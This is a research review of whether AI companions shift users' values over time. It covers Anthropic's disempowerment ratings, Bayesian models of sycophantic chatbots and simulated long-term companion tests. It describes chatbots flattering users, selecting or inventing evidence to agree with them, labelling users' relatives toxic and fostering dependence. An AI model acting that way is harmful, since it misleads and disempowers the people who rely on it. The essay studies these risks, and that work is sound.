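Someone's values are seldom clear from a transcript, so the researchers mostly rated the potential for distortion. They compare this to visiting a doctor, who controls the prescriptions and much of what patients understand about their own health. That control creates a potential for disempowerment even if the doctor never misuses it. For values, the potential arises when a user leaves moral judgments to the AI, because the AI's values may then replace the user's own.

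The rating guide has four levels. A conversation is rated "none" if the AI helps someone work out what matters to them. It is rated "mild" if a user asks once whether it was wrong to stop replying to someone after three dates, and the AI says yes. A conversation in which a user asks across eight messages whether they were selfish in a quarrel about their sister's wedding is rated "moderate". A "severe" case might involve more than 30 messages about divorce, parenting, work and politics from a user who trusts the AI's judgment above their own. Higher stakes and more confident verdicts raise the rating, and pushback from the user lowers it.

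### How the researchers rated conversations they could not read

The study used Clio, Anthropic's tool for analysing conversations without anyone reading them. *Clio* (2024) gives two reasons for avoiding human review: people tell chatbots sensitive things, and reviewers may come across distressing material.

Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, first discarded conversations that seemed irrelevant, such as requests for code, and kept 110,233, or 7.35%. Claude Opus 4.5, a larger model, rated these on the three kinds of distortion and on four "amplifying factors" that might make distortion more likely. For each conversation that showed some sign of a problem, it also wrote a short description of the behaviour. The software then grouped similar descriptions, and a model summarised each group. The researchers saw the summaries and the totals.

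To check the first step, the researchers ran both models on 5,000 conversations that users had chosen to share as feedback. The small model had discarded about 12% of the conversations that the larger one rated moderate or severe on at least one scale. To check the ratings, one person labelled 50 conversations on all seven scales. Opus matched the person's rating exactly in 74% of the 350 ratings and was within one level in 96%.

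The 96% figure is weaker evidence than it seems because the scale has only four levels. A model that always answered "mild" would be within one level of every rating except severe. The rarity of severe cases is a more serious problem. Opus rated about 710 conversations severe for value judgments, or 0.65% of those it examined. If it wrongly gave that rating to one in 300 of the conversations it examined, about half of the 710 would be mistakes, and a check on 50 conversations could not detect an error rate that low. Sharma and colleagues say the method gives a broad picture, not precise estimates.

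### How common the patterns are

Anthropic published a summary of the study with approximate rates for each level.

| What the model rated | Mild | Moderate | Severe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Potential to distort beliefs | 1 in 60 | 1 in 245 | 1 in 1,300 |
| Potential to distort value judgments | 1 in 70 | 1 in 210 | 1 in 2,100 |
| Potential to distort actions | 1 in 47 | 1 in 113 | 1 in 6,000 |
| User's vulnerability | 1 in 40 | 1 in 55 | 1 in 300 |
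| Attachment to the AI | 1 in 150 | 1 in 450–500 | 1 in 1,200 |
| Reliance on the AI | 1 in 150 | 1 in 450–500 | 1 in 2,500 |
| Treating the AI as an authority | 1 in 175 | 1 in 8,500 | 1 in 3,900 |

About one in 190 conversations (7,883) had moderate or severe potential for distorted value judgments. In conversations about relationships and lifestyle, about 8% had moderate or severe potential for at least one kind of distortion (nearer 9.5% in a chart in Anthropic's summary). The rate was below 1% for software development, which made up about 40% of all conversations. Users of AI companions talk mostly about the riskier subjects, so the overall averages probably understate the rate for companions.

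In the value-judgment conversations, Claude mostly gave verdicts on someone's character and advice about what to do. It usually judged partners, relatives or colleagues, and next most often the users themselves. Users almost always asked for the verdict, with questions like "am I wrong", and rarely disputed it. One group of moderate cases closely resembles the invented story of Tess and Otto. In these conversations, Claude called parents and partners toxic or narcissistic and told users they owed these people nothing. Many users then made major decisions about confronting relatives or cutting off contact. Some of those relatives may well have been abusive, but Claude had heard only the users' accounts.

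All four amplifying factors were associated with higher rates of distortion potential, partly because the definitions overlap. One rating guide lists "I trust your judgment more than mine" as a sign of severe value-judgment distortion, and another lists nearly the same words as a sign of treating the AI as an authority. The same model also rated both from the same text. The authority scale has two further problems. Severe cases outnumber moderate ones by about two to one, and the scale also picked up people who had told Claude to call *them* "Master", the reverse of what the researchers were looking for.

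### Signs of realised harm

Opus also checked the conversations rated moderate or severe for signs that the harm had happened. It found that users had taken on distorted beliefs in 0.048% of all conversations (about 720) and had acted against their own values in 0.018% (about 270). Some users in the second group had sent a romantic interest or relative a message that Claude drafted, then came back to say that it did not sound like them.

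The model found no realised distortion of value judgments in the main sample. This is weak evidence about how often it occurs, because the criteria are so strict. Within one conversation, the user must adopt a moral position from the AI, then disown it and blame the AI's influence. The criteria for distorted beliefs do not require regret. Someone content with their changed values, like the conspiracy convert Bob in Carroll and colleagues' toy case, could never count as a case of value distortion. Sharma and colleagues caution that people can lose themselves in a relationship and only recognise it years later.

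### Approval ratings

Claude.ai has thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons, and Anthropic keeps conversations with this feedback longer than others. Sharma and colleagues applied the same ratings to 563,612 of these conversations from October 2024 to November 2025. Conversations with moderate or severe potential for distortion got a higher share of thumbs-up than the average of 79.8%, for every kind of distortion. The share was well below average when there were signs that people had acted against their values or had taken on values they later disowned. It stayed above average when people had come to believe something false, presumably because they did not know it was false.

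Timing could explain part of the higher approval. The share of thumbs-up across all conversations rose from 75.7% in the first month to 83.6% in the last, and conversations with distortion potential also became more common over the year. More of them therefore came from months when users rated all conversations more highly. This could produce a gap of up to about four points even if users had no preference for such conversations. Comparing conversations from the same month would remove this effect.

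To see whether training on people's approval would encourage disempowering replies, the researchers tested a preference model, which predicts the replies people will like and is used to train assistants. They wrote 360 prompts designed to invite disempowering replies, had Claude generate 32 replies to each, and let the preference model choose among them. The replies it chose were disempowering about as often as the replies in general, so overall this model neither favoured such replies nor filtered them out.

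### A rising rate and unchanged people

In the feedback data, moderate and severe ratings became more common during the year, with a sharp increase around June 2025. This roughly coincided with the release of Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4. Sharma and colleagues decline to attribute the rise to these models, partly because it continued gradually for months instead of jumping on the release date.

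The paper offers several other explanations. People may have grown more comfortable telling Claude about their troubles, or more vulnerable people may have started leaving feedback. Better models may also have changed which conversations people rate. For example, if 1,000 rated conversations include 20 with distortion potential and 300 complaints about faulty code, and the complaints stop, the same 20 make up 2.9% of the remaining conversations instead of 2%. A shift towards personal subjects can't fully explain the increase, because the rate also rose within the riskiest subjects.

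None of these explanations requires any individual to have changed. If 2% of existing users' conversations have distortion potential and 6% of newcomers' do, the overall rate doubles to 4% once newcomers account for half of all conversations. An influx of newcomers can also hide a change among existing users. If existing users go from 2% to 3% while newcomers at 1% grow to account for half of all conversations, the overall rate stays at 2%.

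Hicke and Tomlinson (2026), in *Adopt ≠ Adapt*, show that population trends can mislead about how individuals change. They followed 11,905 users of Microsoft's Bing Copilot chatbot between April and September 2024 and compared them with daily samples of all conversations. Across the population, requests to write text grew from 6.1% to 11.6% of conversations, and simple look-ups fell from 62.4% to 49.2%. Individuals' habits changed little. For instance, the complexity of their messages rose by 6% to 10%, while the population's rose about three times as much. Most of the population trend came from new users who behaved differently from earlier ones. Heavy users also differed from other users from the start, so long use does not fully explain their habits.

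The study measured habits such as message length and type of task, which may be more stable than moral views. Its categories were also so broad that if Tess went from asking how to make peace with her sister to asking whether to cut her off, both conversations would probably fall in the same one. Still, the study is a good reason not to read the 2025 rise as evidence that Claude's users were drifting.

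### Later work with similar methods

In 2026 Anthropic let teams from Stanford, Oxford and the AI evaluation group METR use the same tool, Clio, by then renamed "Anthropic Insights", to run their own studies of about 250,000 conversations each. None of the teams repeated the disempowerment ratings, but the Stanford team found that people set the direction and Claude assisted in nearly three-quarters of conversations, which suggests that handing over judgment is the exception.

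The pilot also revealed a weakness that applies to Sharma and colleagues' study. The results depend on how researchers word their questions to the model, and mistakes are hard to catch when nobody can read the conversations. The outside teams first tested their questions on WildChat, a public collection of chats, but some questions that worked there produced misleading categories on Claude's data.

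Cheng and colleagues' study of requests for personal judgments comes closer to what a test of drift needs, because it links each person's prompts over time. The 52 people who donated their histories had underestimated how often they asked for judgments and decisions. Many were surprised and unhappy when they saw the figures, and said they wanted to ask less often.

These donors' requests for judgments had grown as a share of their personal questions, whereas Hicke and Tomlinson's users hardly changed. Both findings can be right because Hicke and Tomlinson's categories were so broad. The donors were also a small group of volunteers. Cheng and colleagues counted requests but did not measure whether people took the advice, so the increase shows a change in habit, which at most might lead to a change in values.

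*From Diagnosis to Inoculation* (2026) compared an existing set of AI-literacy lessons with the three-part scheme and found that the lessons addressed distorted beliefs, values and actions much better than they addressed attachment or reliance.

### What a single transcript misses

Sharma and colleagues' sample may include more than one conversation from the same person, but it doesn't link them. The one-in-190 rate for value judgments could therefore mean that many people occasionally ask for a moral verdict or that a few ask every night, and the second pattern would matter far more for drift.

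The researchers looked at how conversations developed. Most of those with potential to distort beliefs escalated, while most of those with potential to distort value judgments stayed at a steady level. But a model inferred this from the group summaries, which were not always faithful to the transcripts. A steady conversation can also be part of an escalation that spans many conversations. Tess might hold one position all evening in March and a much harsher one all evening in May.

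The rating guide also poses a problem for measuring joint drift, because it gives a rating of "none" when an AI only validates a user's own moral judgment, on the grounds that the user is expressing values they already hold. The table applies the guide to Tess and Otto, with some details added to their story.

| Month | What Tess writes | What Otto replies | Likely rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| January | Complains about her sister | Suggests a calm talk | None |
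| March | Asks once whether skipping lunch was wrong | Says she has a right to some peace | Mild |
| May | Asks eight times whether muting her sister is selfish | Calls it a healthy boundary each time | Moderate |
| September | Says that one critical remark is enough to cut off her father | Agrees | None |

The rating falls back to "none" in September, when the norm is at its most extreme. By then Tess has adopted Otto's verdict and no longer needs to ask for it. Otto's reply would count toward the rating only if he did more than agree, for example by judging her father's character. A company that tracked these ratings could conclude that the relationship had become healthier.

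### Who decides that a judgment is inauthentic

To call someone's value judgment inauthentic, a rater needs some idea of what that person really values. Critics can object that raters will substitute their own views. For example, a religious user who asks for moral guidance may be acting on a deeply held belief that people should seek it. The guide's preferred reply, in which the AI asks what matters to the user and offers several perspectives, also reflects a particular ideal of the independent individual. Sharma and colleagues link their approach to the psychotherapist Carl Rogers, who aimed to help clients act on their own values. The rater in this study was also a model made by the company whose product it was rating.

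Sharma and colleagues answer that they have no list of correct values for people to hold. They think each person must discover their own values, and that an AI that substitutes its own judgment risks disempowering people even when the aim is to help. They also say that deferring to someone, changing one's behaviour or losing a skill is not disempowering in itself. Children defer to parents, for example, and adults sometimes choose to give up authority. They consider such changes disempowering when the person ends up with false beliefs, or with judgments and actions that don't fit their values. They also allow that the high approval ratings may reflect a lasting human desire to defer.

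This answer works well for realised distortion, where the user's own regret decides the rating, although that standard misses distorted judgments the user doesn't regret. It works less well for potential distortion, because the model still has to rate how high the stakes are and distinguish agreeing with a user from judging on the user's behalf. In one of the guide's examples, a user's parents want them to study engineering instead of art, and a single reply firmly siding with the parents is rated "moderate". Someone who thinks the young should listen to their parents might see nothing wrong with that reply. The ratings are easiest to defend as a count of how often people hand moral questions to an AI, which doesn't require knowing users' true values.

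### Turning the ratings into a measure of drift

Sharma and colleagues call for research that covers several sessions and includes interviews with users. With a user's consent, a researcher could collect all of that person's conversations and compare the later ones with the earlier ones. Because each person would be compared only with themselves, the arrival of new users could not create a false trend.

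The existing four-level rating would be too coarse to detect drift in a single person. Suppose Tess has 50 conversations about relationships in the spring and 50 in the autumn, and four of the spring conversations (8%) are rated moderate or severe. If her true rate doubled, about eight of the autumn conversations would be, but a split at least that uneven would occur about 39% of the time even if her rate had not changed. Across 100 users like her, the same doubling would produce about 400 such conversations in the spring and 800 in the autumn, which would be easy to detect.

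Linked conversations would also allow a more direct measure, in which the model records who stated each moral verdict first and whether the other party later used it as a premise. It would record "healthy boundary" as Otto's phrase in May and as part of Tess's own reasoning in September. The September conversation looks harmless alone, but the link to May would show that she had adopted the idea. A researcher would also need to count the verdicts Tess ignored, because a companion that offers hundreds will match some of her later views by luck. Repeated probes would show whether she had held the view all along, and would provide her own account of her values in place of a guess.

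The researcher would have to rate the user and the AI separately to identify which of them changed, because a single score combines how much judgment the user delegates with how much the AI accepts. The change would be Tess's if she asked for more verdicts each month while Otto answered the same kinds of question in the same way, and Otto's if his verdicts became harsher while her questions stayed the same.

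## Simulated users and the feedback loop

The most direct test of whether a companion can move people to norms they once rejected would be to assign some people a companion built to do so and follow them for months, but this would mean deliberately leading them astray. Researchers have randomised milder features, such as flattery, for a few weeks. Mehta and colleagues considered a comparable experiment on delusions unethical and used donated logs instead. A simulation puts no real person at risk. Some simulations represent the user with equations, which keeps every assumption visible. Others use a language model to simulate the user, which makes the conversations more lifelike but hides many of the assumptions inside the model.

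### A perfectly rational user

Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*, used equations. Their user wants to know which of two states of the world is true, for example whether a vaccine is safe or dangerous. She starts undecided, at 50%, and revises her belief by Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence. If the vaccine is in fact safe, her odds on the false state change like this:

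odds(after) = odds(before) × *P*(report | dangerous) / *P*(report | safe)

Each round has four steps:

1. The user states a view, chosen at random in proportion to her belief. If she is 60% sure of danger, she says "dangerous" 60% of the time.
2. The chatbot sees two news items. Each is alarming with probability 2/5 if the vaccine is safe and 3/5 if it is dangerous.
3. The chatbot reports one item. With probability π, the sycophancy rate, it gives whichever report best supports the view she just stated, and invents one if neither item fits. Otherwise it picks an item at random and reports it truthfully.
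4. The user updates her belief.

In the basic version, she assumes that the chatbot always picks at random. An alarming report therefore multiplies her odds by (3/5) / (2/5), or 1.5, and a reassuring one divides them by 1.5. The table shows five invented rounds in which the chatbot is sycophantic every time. The last column shows what would happen if the chatbot could choose only among true items.

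| Round | View she states | Alarming items, out of two | Belief in danger, inventing allowed | Belief in danger, true items only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Dangerous | 1 | 60% | 60% |
| 2 | Dangerous | 0 | 69% | 50% |
| 3 | Safe | 1 | 60% | 40% |
| 4 | Dangerous | 1 | 69% | 50% |
| 5 | Dangerous | 1 | 77% | 60% |

Four of the ten items were alarming, exactly the share expected if the vaccine is safe. If she had read all ten, her belief that the vaccine was dangerous would have fallen to 31%. The truthful chatbot left her at 60%. It reported only true items, but it selected ones that agreed with her, and she mistook them for random draws from the news.

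### How many users end up confident and wrong

Chandra and colleagues ran 10,000 conversations of up to 100 rounds at each sycophancy rate from 0 to 1, in steps of 0.1. They counted how often the user ever became at least 99% sure of the false state, a level of certainty that takes 12 more alarming reports than reassuring ones. With an impartial chatbot this almost never happened. It was significantly more common even at a rate of 0.1, and at a rate of 1 it happened to half of users. A chatbot that invented reports at random, without regard to the user's view, misled fewer users at every rate above zero, so agreeing with the user adds to the harm done by false reports.

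The paper plots the rates in between. They can also be calculated from its parameters for a conversation with no time limit:

| Sycophancy rate | Inventing allowed | True items only |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.8% | 0.8% |
| 0.5 | 31% | 6% |
| 0.8 | 44% | 12% |
| 1 | 50% | 15% |

The shares within 100 rounds are somewhat lower, mainly for the truthful chatbot, which works more slowly. Restricting a chatbot to true reports therefore removes most of the danger in this model, but much more remains than with an impartial chatbot.

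The loop persists only above a minimum level of sycophancy. A user who is almost certain of danger says so nearly every time, so a chatbot that can invent reports will alarm her with probability π + 0.4(1 − π), which is more than half only if π is above 1/6. For the truthful chatbot, the threshold is 5/12. Below these values, ordinary evidence tends to make her less certain of danger.

Real chatbots may fall on either side of the lower threshold. Chandra and colleagues use a range of 50% to 70%, taken from tests by Fanous and co-authors, as an order-of-magnitude estimate. But *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (Batista and Griffiths, 2026) reports that models in the same tests gave up a correct answer for a wrong one in only 14.7% of cases. If that figure better reflects how often chatbots abandon the truth to please someone, the rate is just under the threshold.

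### Users who have been warned

Chandra and colleagues then simulated a user who knows the chatbot may be sycophantic and estimates its rate of sycophancy during the conversation. Far fewer of these users became confident in the false state. With the inventing chatbot, their risk was significantly above the impartial baseline only at rates from 0.1 to 0.5, because heavier sycophancy is easy to spot. With the truthful chatbot, the risk kept rising with the rate. These users did worse with the truthful chatbot than with the inventing one, probably because selection of facts is harder to detect than invention.

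The warned user has a correct model of how the chatbot works. Ville's inequality, a theorem in probability, therefore implies that at most one such user in 99 can ever reach 99% confidence in the false state, averaged evenly over all sycophancy rates. Chandra and colleagues respond to this kind of reassurance by citing a remark by Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, that 0.1% of a billion users is still a million people.

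### The assumptions behind the result

The outcome depends heavily on the user's starting belief. With an inventing chatbot at a rate of 0.8, 44% of undecided users eventually become sure of the false state. For users who begin 88% sure of the truth, the same calculation gives about 0.2%, because they mostly state the correct view and the chatbot agrees with it. The model explains how an undecided person becomes certain much better than it explains how someone like Tess moves from one side of a question to far over on the other. In the earlier worked example, that shift required a companion whose replies went further than the user did.

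The user also has no other source of information and never forgets a report. Ghosh, Bhattacharya and Chakrabarti (2026), in *Escape from Delusional Echo Trap*, add a natural pull back towards doubt. With *H* for the log-odds of the false view, and no initial leaning either way, their equation becomes

d*H*/d*t* = *aH* − 2*r* sinh *H*

Here *r* is the rate at which the user would switch between views without a chatbot, and *a* is the strength of the feedback, which is how much the chatbot echoes the user multiplied by how much the user likes flattery. If *a* is below 2*r*, the user always returns to 50%. If *a* is above 2*r*, 50% becomes unstable and two new resting points appear. For *r* = 0.5, they are about 26% and 74% when *a* is 1.2, and 10% and 90% when *a* is 2. If people work this way, a modest increase in flattery could have no lasting effect on one user and a large one on another.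 Ghosh and colleagues chose these parameters for illustration and did not estimate them from people.

The assumption most open to challenge is that users take reports at face value. Conlon and Schwardmann's participants seemed to discount flattery. AI advice moved those who used AI at least weekly further from their first leanings than it moved others, perhaps because experience had taught them to discount flattery. Batista and Griffiths found less discounting. They asked 557 people to guess the rule behind sets of three numbers, with a chatbot supplying examples. Of those given random examples that fitted the rule, 29.5% found it, compared with 5.9% of those who used an ordinary chatbot. The ordinary chatbot also made people more confident. Flattered participants could not tell a helpful example from an agreeable one, and people probably can't tell the difference in advice about a relative's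 motives either.

A user who wrongly trusts a chatbot but otherwise reasons perfectly can be easier to mislead than one who stubbornly ignores it or one who asks a friend. The basic version of Chandra and colleagues' model therefore doesn't justify describing their ideal reasoner as an upper limit on how robust people could be, as they do, or treating the result as a lower limit on drift, as Yao does.

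### From beliefs to values

*Rethinking AI Psychosis* (2026) criticises accounts of sycophancy for concentrating on how chatbots reinforce beliefs. Chandra and colleagues acknowledge that theirs addresses only this narrow question. A small extension shows what it leaves out. Suppose Tess will cut off her sister if

*p* × *h* > *w*

where *p* is how likely she thinks it is that her sister meant harm, *h* is how bad that harm would be, and *w* is the weight she gives to family loyalty. Let *h* be 100 and *w* be 60. If Otto's replies raise *p* from 0.3 to 0.7, the left side goes from 30 to 70 and she cuts contact, but her values are the same. Good evidence that her sister meant no harm would bring her back. If *w* has instead fallen to 20, she will cut contact even at *p* = 0.3, and correcting the facts may not be enough.

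The Bayesian model can change *p* but has no rule for changing *w*. Otto's approval is not a report about a hidden fact, so Bayes' rule doesn't determine how much it should change her *w*. The modeler has to specify whether *w* responds to approval, to repetition or to her own past choices, and how quickly it recovers. The model would also need a companion with a position of its own. Chandra and colleagues' chatbot has a fixed sycophancy rate and no memory, so only the user can drift.

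*AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) points to a suitable framework from Carroll and co-authors, the dynamic-reward Markov decision process. This framework describes a series of decisions in which what the person wants is part of the situation, so the AI's actions can change it. Researchers can use it to state the problem formally, but they still need data to estimate the size of each change.

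### Thirty simulated days with a companion

Many simulations with language models are short. *LLM Safety for Children* (2025), for example, limited its simulated conversations to five turns because of computing costs. *Long-Term Simulation Exposes Cognitive-Developmental Risks in AI Companions* (Shen, Li and colleagues, 2026) simulated a longer period of 30 days, with up to seven turns per day, using a three-part framework called Theater-Stage-Judge.

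- **Theater** writes the day's events. It drafts three possible scenes, a semi-random process picks one, and the user and the companion both receive the three most relevant memories of earlier days.
- **Stage** plays the user. It stores traits such as separation anxiety as numbers from 0 to 1, turns them into an inner monologue, and gives this to the model that writes the user's messages. After each day, another model raises or lowers each number by at most 0.2.
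- **Judge**, run on OpenAI's GPT-4.1, scores the companion's replies each day from 0 (high risk) to 4 (excellent). After a score of 0 or 1, it looks back for the earliest reply that led there, and takes a point off earlier days that it links to the problem.

The simulated users belonged to four age groups (3–6, 7–13, 14–18 and 19–29) and had low, moderate or high psychological vulnerability. For each age group, the researchers defined six risks, one each for sense of reality, trust in the AI's knowledge, emotional dependence, social skills, values and behavioural safety. Testing six companion models on every combination gave 432 trials and 12,960 simulated days.

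Average scores were lowest for trust (2.64) and emotional dependence (2.78), and higher for values (about 3.1). Of the 24 specific risks, the models did worst at supporting young adults' autonomy (1.92) and encouraging their contact with other people (2.06). When adolescents tested the limits of intimacy with the companion, all six models scored lower with moderately vulnerable users than with highly vulnerable ones, possibly because open distress triggers safeguards that subtler hints do not.

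### Which risks short tests missed

Shen and colleagues examined what a short test would miss by tracking the share of trials in which the average score so far was at least as high as on day 1. By day 30, the share had fallen to between 37.5% for MiniMax-M2.5 and 55.6% for GPT-4o. It levelled off around day 20, or 140 turns, which they treat as the minimum for a stable estimate. Adolescents had the most delayed risk, particularly in how companions handled crises and whether they offered a range of viewpoints. Emotional dependence scored badly but was mostly visible early, so a short test would have detected it.

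This measure can fall even if a companion never changes. Suppose a coin toss decides whether a companion scores 3 or 4 each day. A trial that starts with a 4 drops below its baseline at the first 3 and can't recover, because 4 is the maximum, while a trial that starts with a 3 can never drop below its baseline. The share therefore falls from 100% on day 1 to about 50%, which is close to the six models' average of 47%.

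The same problem affects the results on values. The largest fall that Shen and colleagues list, to 17%, was for reinforcing social norms with the youngest children, even though the models handled this risk relatively well. A companion whose behavior never changed would still end at 14% if it scored 4 on nine days in ten and 3 on the rest. Comparing average scores in the first and last weeks would be a better test of whether replies got worse. The low average scores don't have this weakness, so they are the more reliable finding.

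The backward search for causes needs similar care. A judge that is told a conversation ended badly and asked to find where it began to go wrong is likely to pick some point, even if there was no clear one. Three experts rescored 100 episodes and agreed well with the judge (weighted κ of 0.79), but they checked only its scores, not the causes it identified.

### Whether simulated users behave like people

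Theater-Stage-Judge measures the companion's replies, so it does not show that any real user's values would change. The simulated user changes according to rules the researchers wrote. These cap change at 0.2 a day, which still allows a simulated child to go from no separation anxiety to the maximum in five days. Shen and colleagues say they aimed for users who behave plausibly enough to expose risks, without representing the population. That aim is reasonable for a safety test, but it makes the simulated user's path a poor forecast of a real user's.

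Simulated users also share the habits of the models that play them. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compared 31 simulators with 451 people on 165 tasks. The simulators were too cooperative, too alike in style and too positive in their feedback, and they rarely showed realistic frustration. A simulated Tess with these habits might accept Otto's suggestions too easily and never close the app in annoyance. Unlike Dohnány and colleagues, Shen and colleagues used several models to play the users. However, GPT-4o played the youngest and oldest users, so it played both user and companion in half of the trials that tested it as a companion.

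The values assigned to simulated users may also cause a study to underestimate drift. *The Failure Happens Before the Drift* (2026) gave simulated people value profiles based on the World Values Survey, an international study of public attitudes, and had them talk repeatedly. Only 1.9% of those played by GPT-4o drifted by the strict definition. But the simulated population did not match the survey, in which many people hold moderate values. A model told to play someone with certain values may exaggerate them and hold to them more firmly than a person would, so it might show no drift where real users would change. A simulator with built-in psychological updating could show drift because its rules require it.

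*SimulatorArena* (2025) concludes that simulated users can be an effective, cheap substitute for people when evaluating assistants on tasks. A task usually has an outcome to check, such as whether the assistant solved a problem, but a year with a companion has no correct outcome to check against. *VERA-MH* (2026), a test of chatbots in mental health, notes that it is unclear what simulated conversations should be compared with to judge their realism, since people talk to chatbots more directly than to therapists.

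Developers of similar tests acknowledge this gap. *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior* (2026) calls its simulated users approximations, "not empirically calibrated digital twins of real patients". *SimAI* (2026), which simulates psychiatric patients, states that its safety findings depend on the simulator's validity. *Remembering Is Not Enough* (2026) bases its simulated users on real people's long-term chat logs. This should make their topics and wording more realistic, but it does not guarantee that they will respond to months of flattery as real people would.

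### Fitting simulations to real results

Several results from trials and logs could replace invented numbers in a simulation.

| What the simulation needs | Result that could set it | Source | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| How far one conversation moves a moral judgment | Half a point on a nine-point scale, towards leniency | Teng and colleagues | The chatbot had instructions to persuade |
| How much users discount flattery | People with opposite leanings ended 0.22 standard deviations closer | Conlon and Schwardmann | Single decisions, many of them economic |
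| What repeated flattery adds | 0.19 standard deviations over 12 conversations | Ibrahim and colleagues | Measured where people seek advice |
| How messages affect later messages | Strength and half-life of four paths of influence | Mehta and colleagues | 19 people who reported harm |
| How fast an effect fades afterwards | From 12.9 to 1.9 points in 5 to 10 months | *AI out-persuades expert humans* | Political attitudes after one conversation |

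Some of these numbers are unstable. The coefficient for the user's influence on the chatbot is 2.57 in one version of Mehta and colleagues' paper and 5.68 in another, which changes the effect on the next reply from 0.59 to about 1.25 log-odds. Researchers should therefore run simulations across the whole plausible range and report which conclusions hold throughout.

Fitting a simulation to known results also proves little, because a model with enough adjustable parameters can match almost anything. A fairer test is to predict results that were not used to fit the model. Researchers could tune simulated users on the sycophantic and neutral groups in Ibrahim and colleagues' three-week trial, then predict how people responded to the chatbot that challenged them. They could also tune a simulation on the first months of each dated log and predict the later months.

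No existing dataset allows this test for values over months, because none combines repeated measurements of a user's values with the companion's replies. Until one does, simulations are more useful for finding weaknesses in companions than for estimating how much people's values will change. If, after 30 simulated days, a companion endorses cutting off a father over one remark, its maker can fix that without knowing how many real users would have agreed.

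## Tests of whether the companion itself changes

In joint drift, the companion changes as well as the user. The trials of warmth and flattery could not show this because researchers had fixed the chatbot's manner. Other researchers have tested only whether the model changes, mostly with scripted or simulated users. They agree that a model's replies depend on the earlier conversation, but disagree about whether the resulting shift fades, levels off or persists.

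### How a model with fixed weights can change

A model's weights are the numbers it learned in training. Chatting with a companion doesn't normally alter them, but the same weights can produce different answers when the text before a question differs. Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*, write this as

*p*(*y* | *x*, ∅) → *p*(*y* | *x*, *c*)

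where *x* is a question, *y* is an answer, *c* is the accumulated context and ∅ is an empty one. In the worked example, Otto could therefore go from 20 to 79 with the same weights throughout. A copy of the model with no history would still answer near 20.

Stored memory extends this effect beyond what fits in the context window, and it can lead the assistant to treat a user's opinion as fact. In *Agents Don't Just Agree, They Remember*, Mao, Zhao and colleagues (2026) use the term "persistent sycophancy" for assistants that save a user's claim and then treat it as trusted context in a later chat. If Tess complains in May that her aunt is toxic and the app saves the remark as a note about the aunt, Otto may start from that judgment in September.

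Some developers want companions to change. *A Multi-Timescale Recursive Self-Improvement Engine for Open-Ended Persona Growth* (Li, 2026) presents a persona that revises its own stored state so that a relationship can build on it. A test of such a companion has to separate the growth its designer intended from unintended drift.

A provider's update is different because it can change a companion's replies to every user at once, whatever they have said.

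### Personas over many simulated sessions

ANCHOR, a benchmark that Venkit and co-authors released in July 2026, tests whether companions keep their personas over repeated sessions. It has 2,008 synthetic conversations covering 27 personas, nine interaction schedules, three memory settings and four models. It also includes a 102-item questionnaire and a recall test.

*RealCompanion* (2026), a later benchmark based on real conversations, reports ANCHOR's main results. Trajectory accuracy, which concerns the course of an interaction over time, averaged 44.4%. Recall of the user's state was close to 25%, which is chance with four options. None of the memory settings solved either problem.

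These scores show that companions are unreliable over time, but not which way they change. A persona can fail by turning into a generic assistant, by contradicting itself or by becoming more like the user, and only the last suggests joint drift. If Otto lost his persona and answered like the default model, he might even return to his January advice. Poor recall makes it harder for a pair to build on an old norm, but it also prevents a companion that can't remember how Tess was in January from pointing out that she has changed.

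ANCHOR's questionnaire results did not match the companions' behaviour. A companion could therefore pass a questionnaire about its values while acting on different ones. Otto might keep answering that family loyalty matters and still approve every message in which Tess cuts off a relative.

The scores also depended on which model served as the judge. This would matter less for measuring change if each judge's bias were constant. If one judge rates every reply 10 points more permissive than another does, their scores will show the same difference between January and September. But a judge that becomes more lenient as conversations get longer or more affectionate would produce a trend even if the companion stayed the same.

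Another problem with synthetic conversations is that a model playing a character may not stay in character. *Prompting Against Persona Drift* (2026) reports that in 200 simulated conversations without correction, the average score on one scale of persona stability fell from 27.5 at the first checkpoint to 7.6 at the last. Repeating the full persona at intervals raised the final score only to about 13. If the simulated user drifts this much, a change in the companion may be a response to that drift.

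### Copying the conversation and asking a neutral question

Chen's *Pole-Anchored Measurement of Relational Positioning*, also from July 2026, used a more controlled test. An LLM judge scores each reply from 0 (directs the user towards other people) to 6 (presents the model as the user's only support), regardless of warmth. A warm reply that encourages Tess to message her sister would score near 0, and an equally warm one telling her that nobody else understands her would score near 6.

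The test has four steps:

1. Build up two conversations with the same model, one that encourages dependence and one that keeps boundaries.
2. Replace the instructions that set up each relationship with generic ones, and continue both conversations with identical neutral messages.
3. Copy each conversation, add the same neutral probe to the copy, and score the reply.
4. Discard the copy.

Discarding the copy keeps the test from changing Otto. If a researcher asked him every week about cutting off fathers, the questions and his answers would become part of the history that shapes his next reply. The same problem is unavoidable with Tess because she will remember being asked.

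On a scale from 0 to 100, the two histories stayed about 60 points apart, even after Chen removed the original instructions. The gap reached its full size within about six turns and did not grow with length in conversations of up to 36 turns. Deleting the messages that had shifted a model's stance restored the earlier stance, but continuing the conversation with those messages left in barely restored it. Shuffling the messages that had established the relationship made little difference. Chen calls this a "history-carried lock-in".

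The shift can occur without special instructions. When a generic assistant took over an existing conversation in a dependent style, 93% of the shift survived a stretch of neutral messages. *The Persona Is Still There, but Who Is Speaking?* (2026) similarly reports that all 20 sessions kept their persona when researchers removed its instructions after a conversation rich in that persona. The amount that persists varies with the method, though. In another of Chen's comparisons, 46% of the shift persisted for the relational stance, 58% for preferred topics and 78% for facts about the user.

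"Lock-in" may sound more permanent than it is, because the old messages stayed in the context throughout, and a model should be expected to answer differently when it reads a different history. Chen's stronger evidence is that a stance built up over many turns lasted, while a single assertion lost about 80% of its effect with each turn even though it was still in the context. Deleting messages undoes the effect, so a companion might also lose its stance when old messages no longer fit in the context window, unless its stored notes preserve it.

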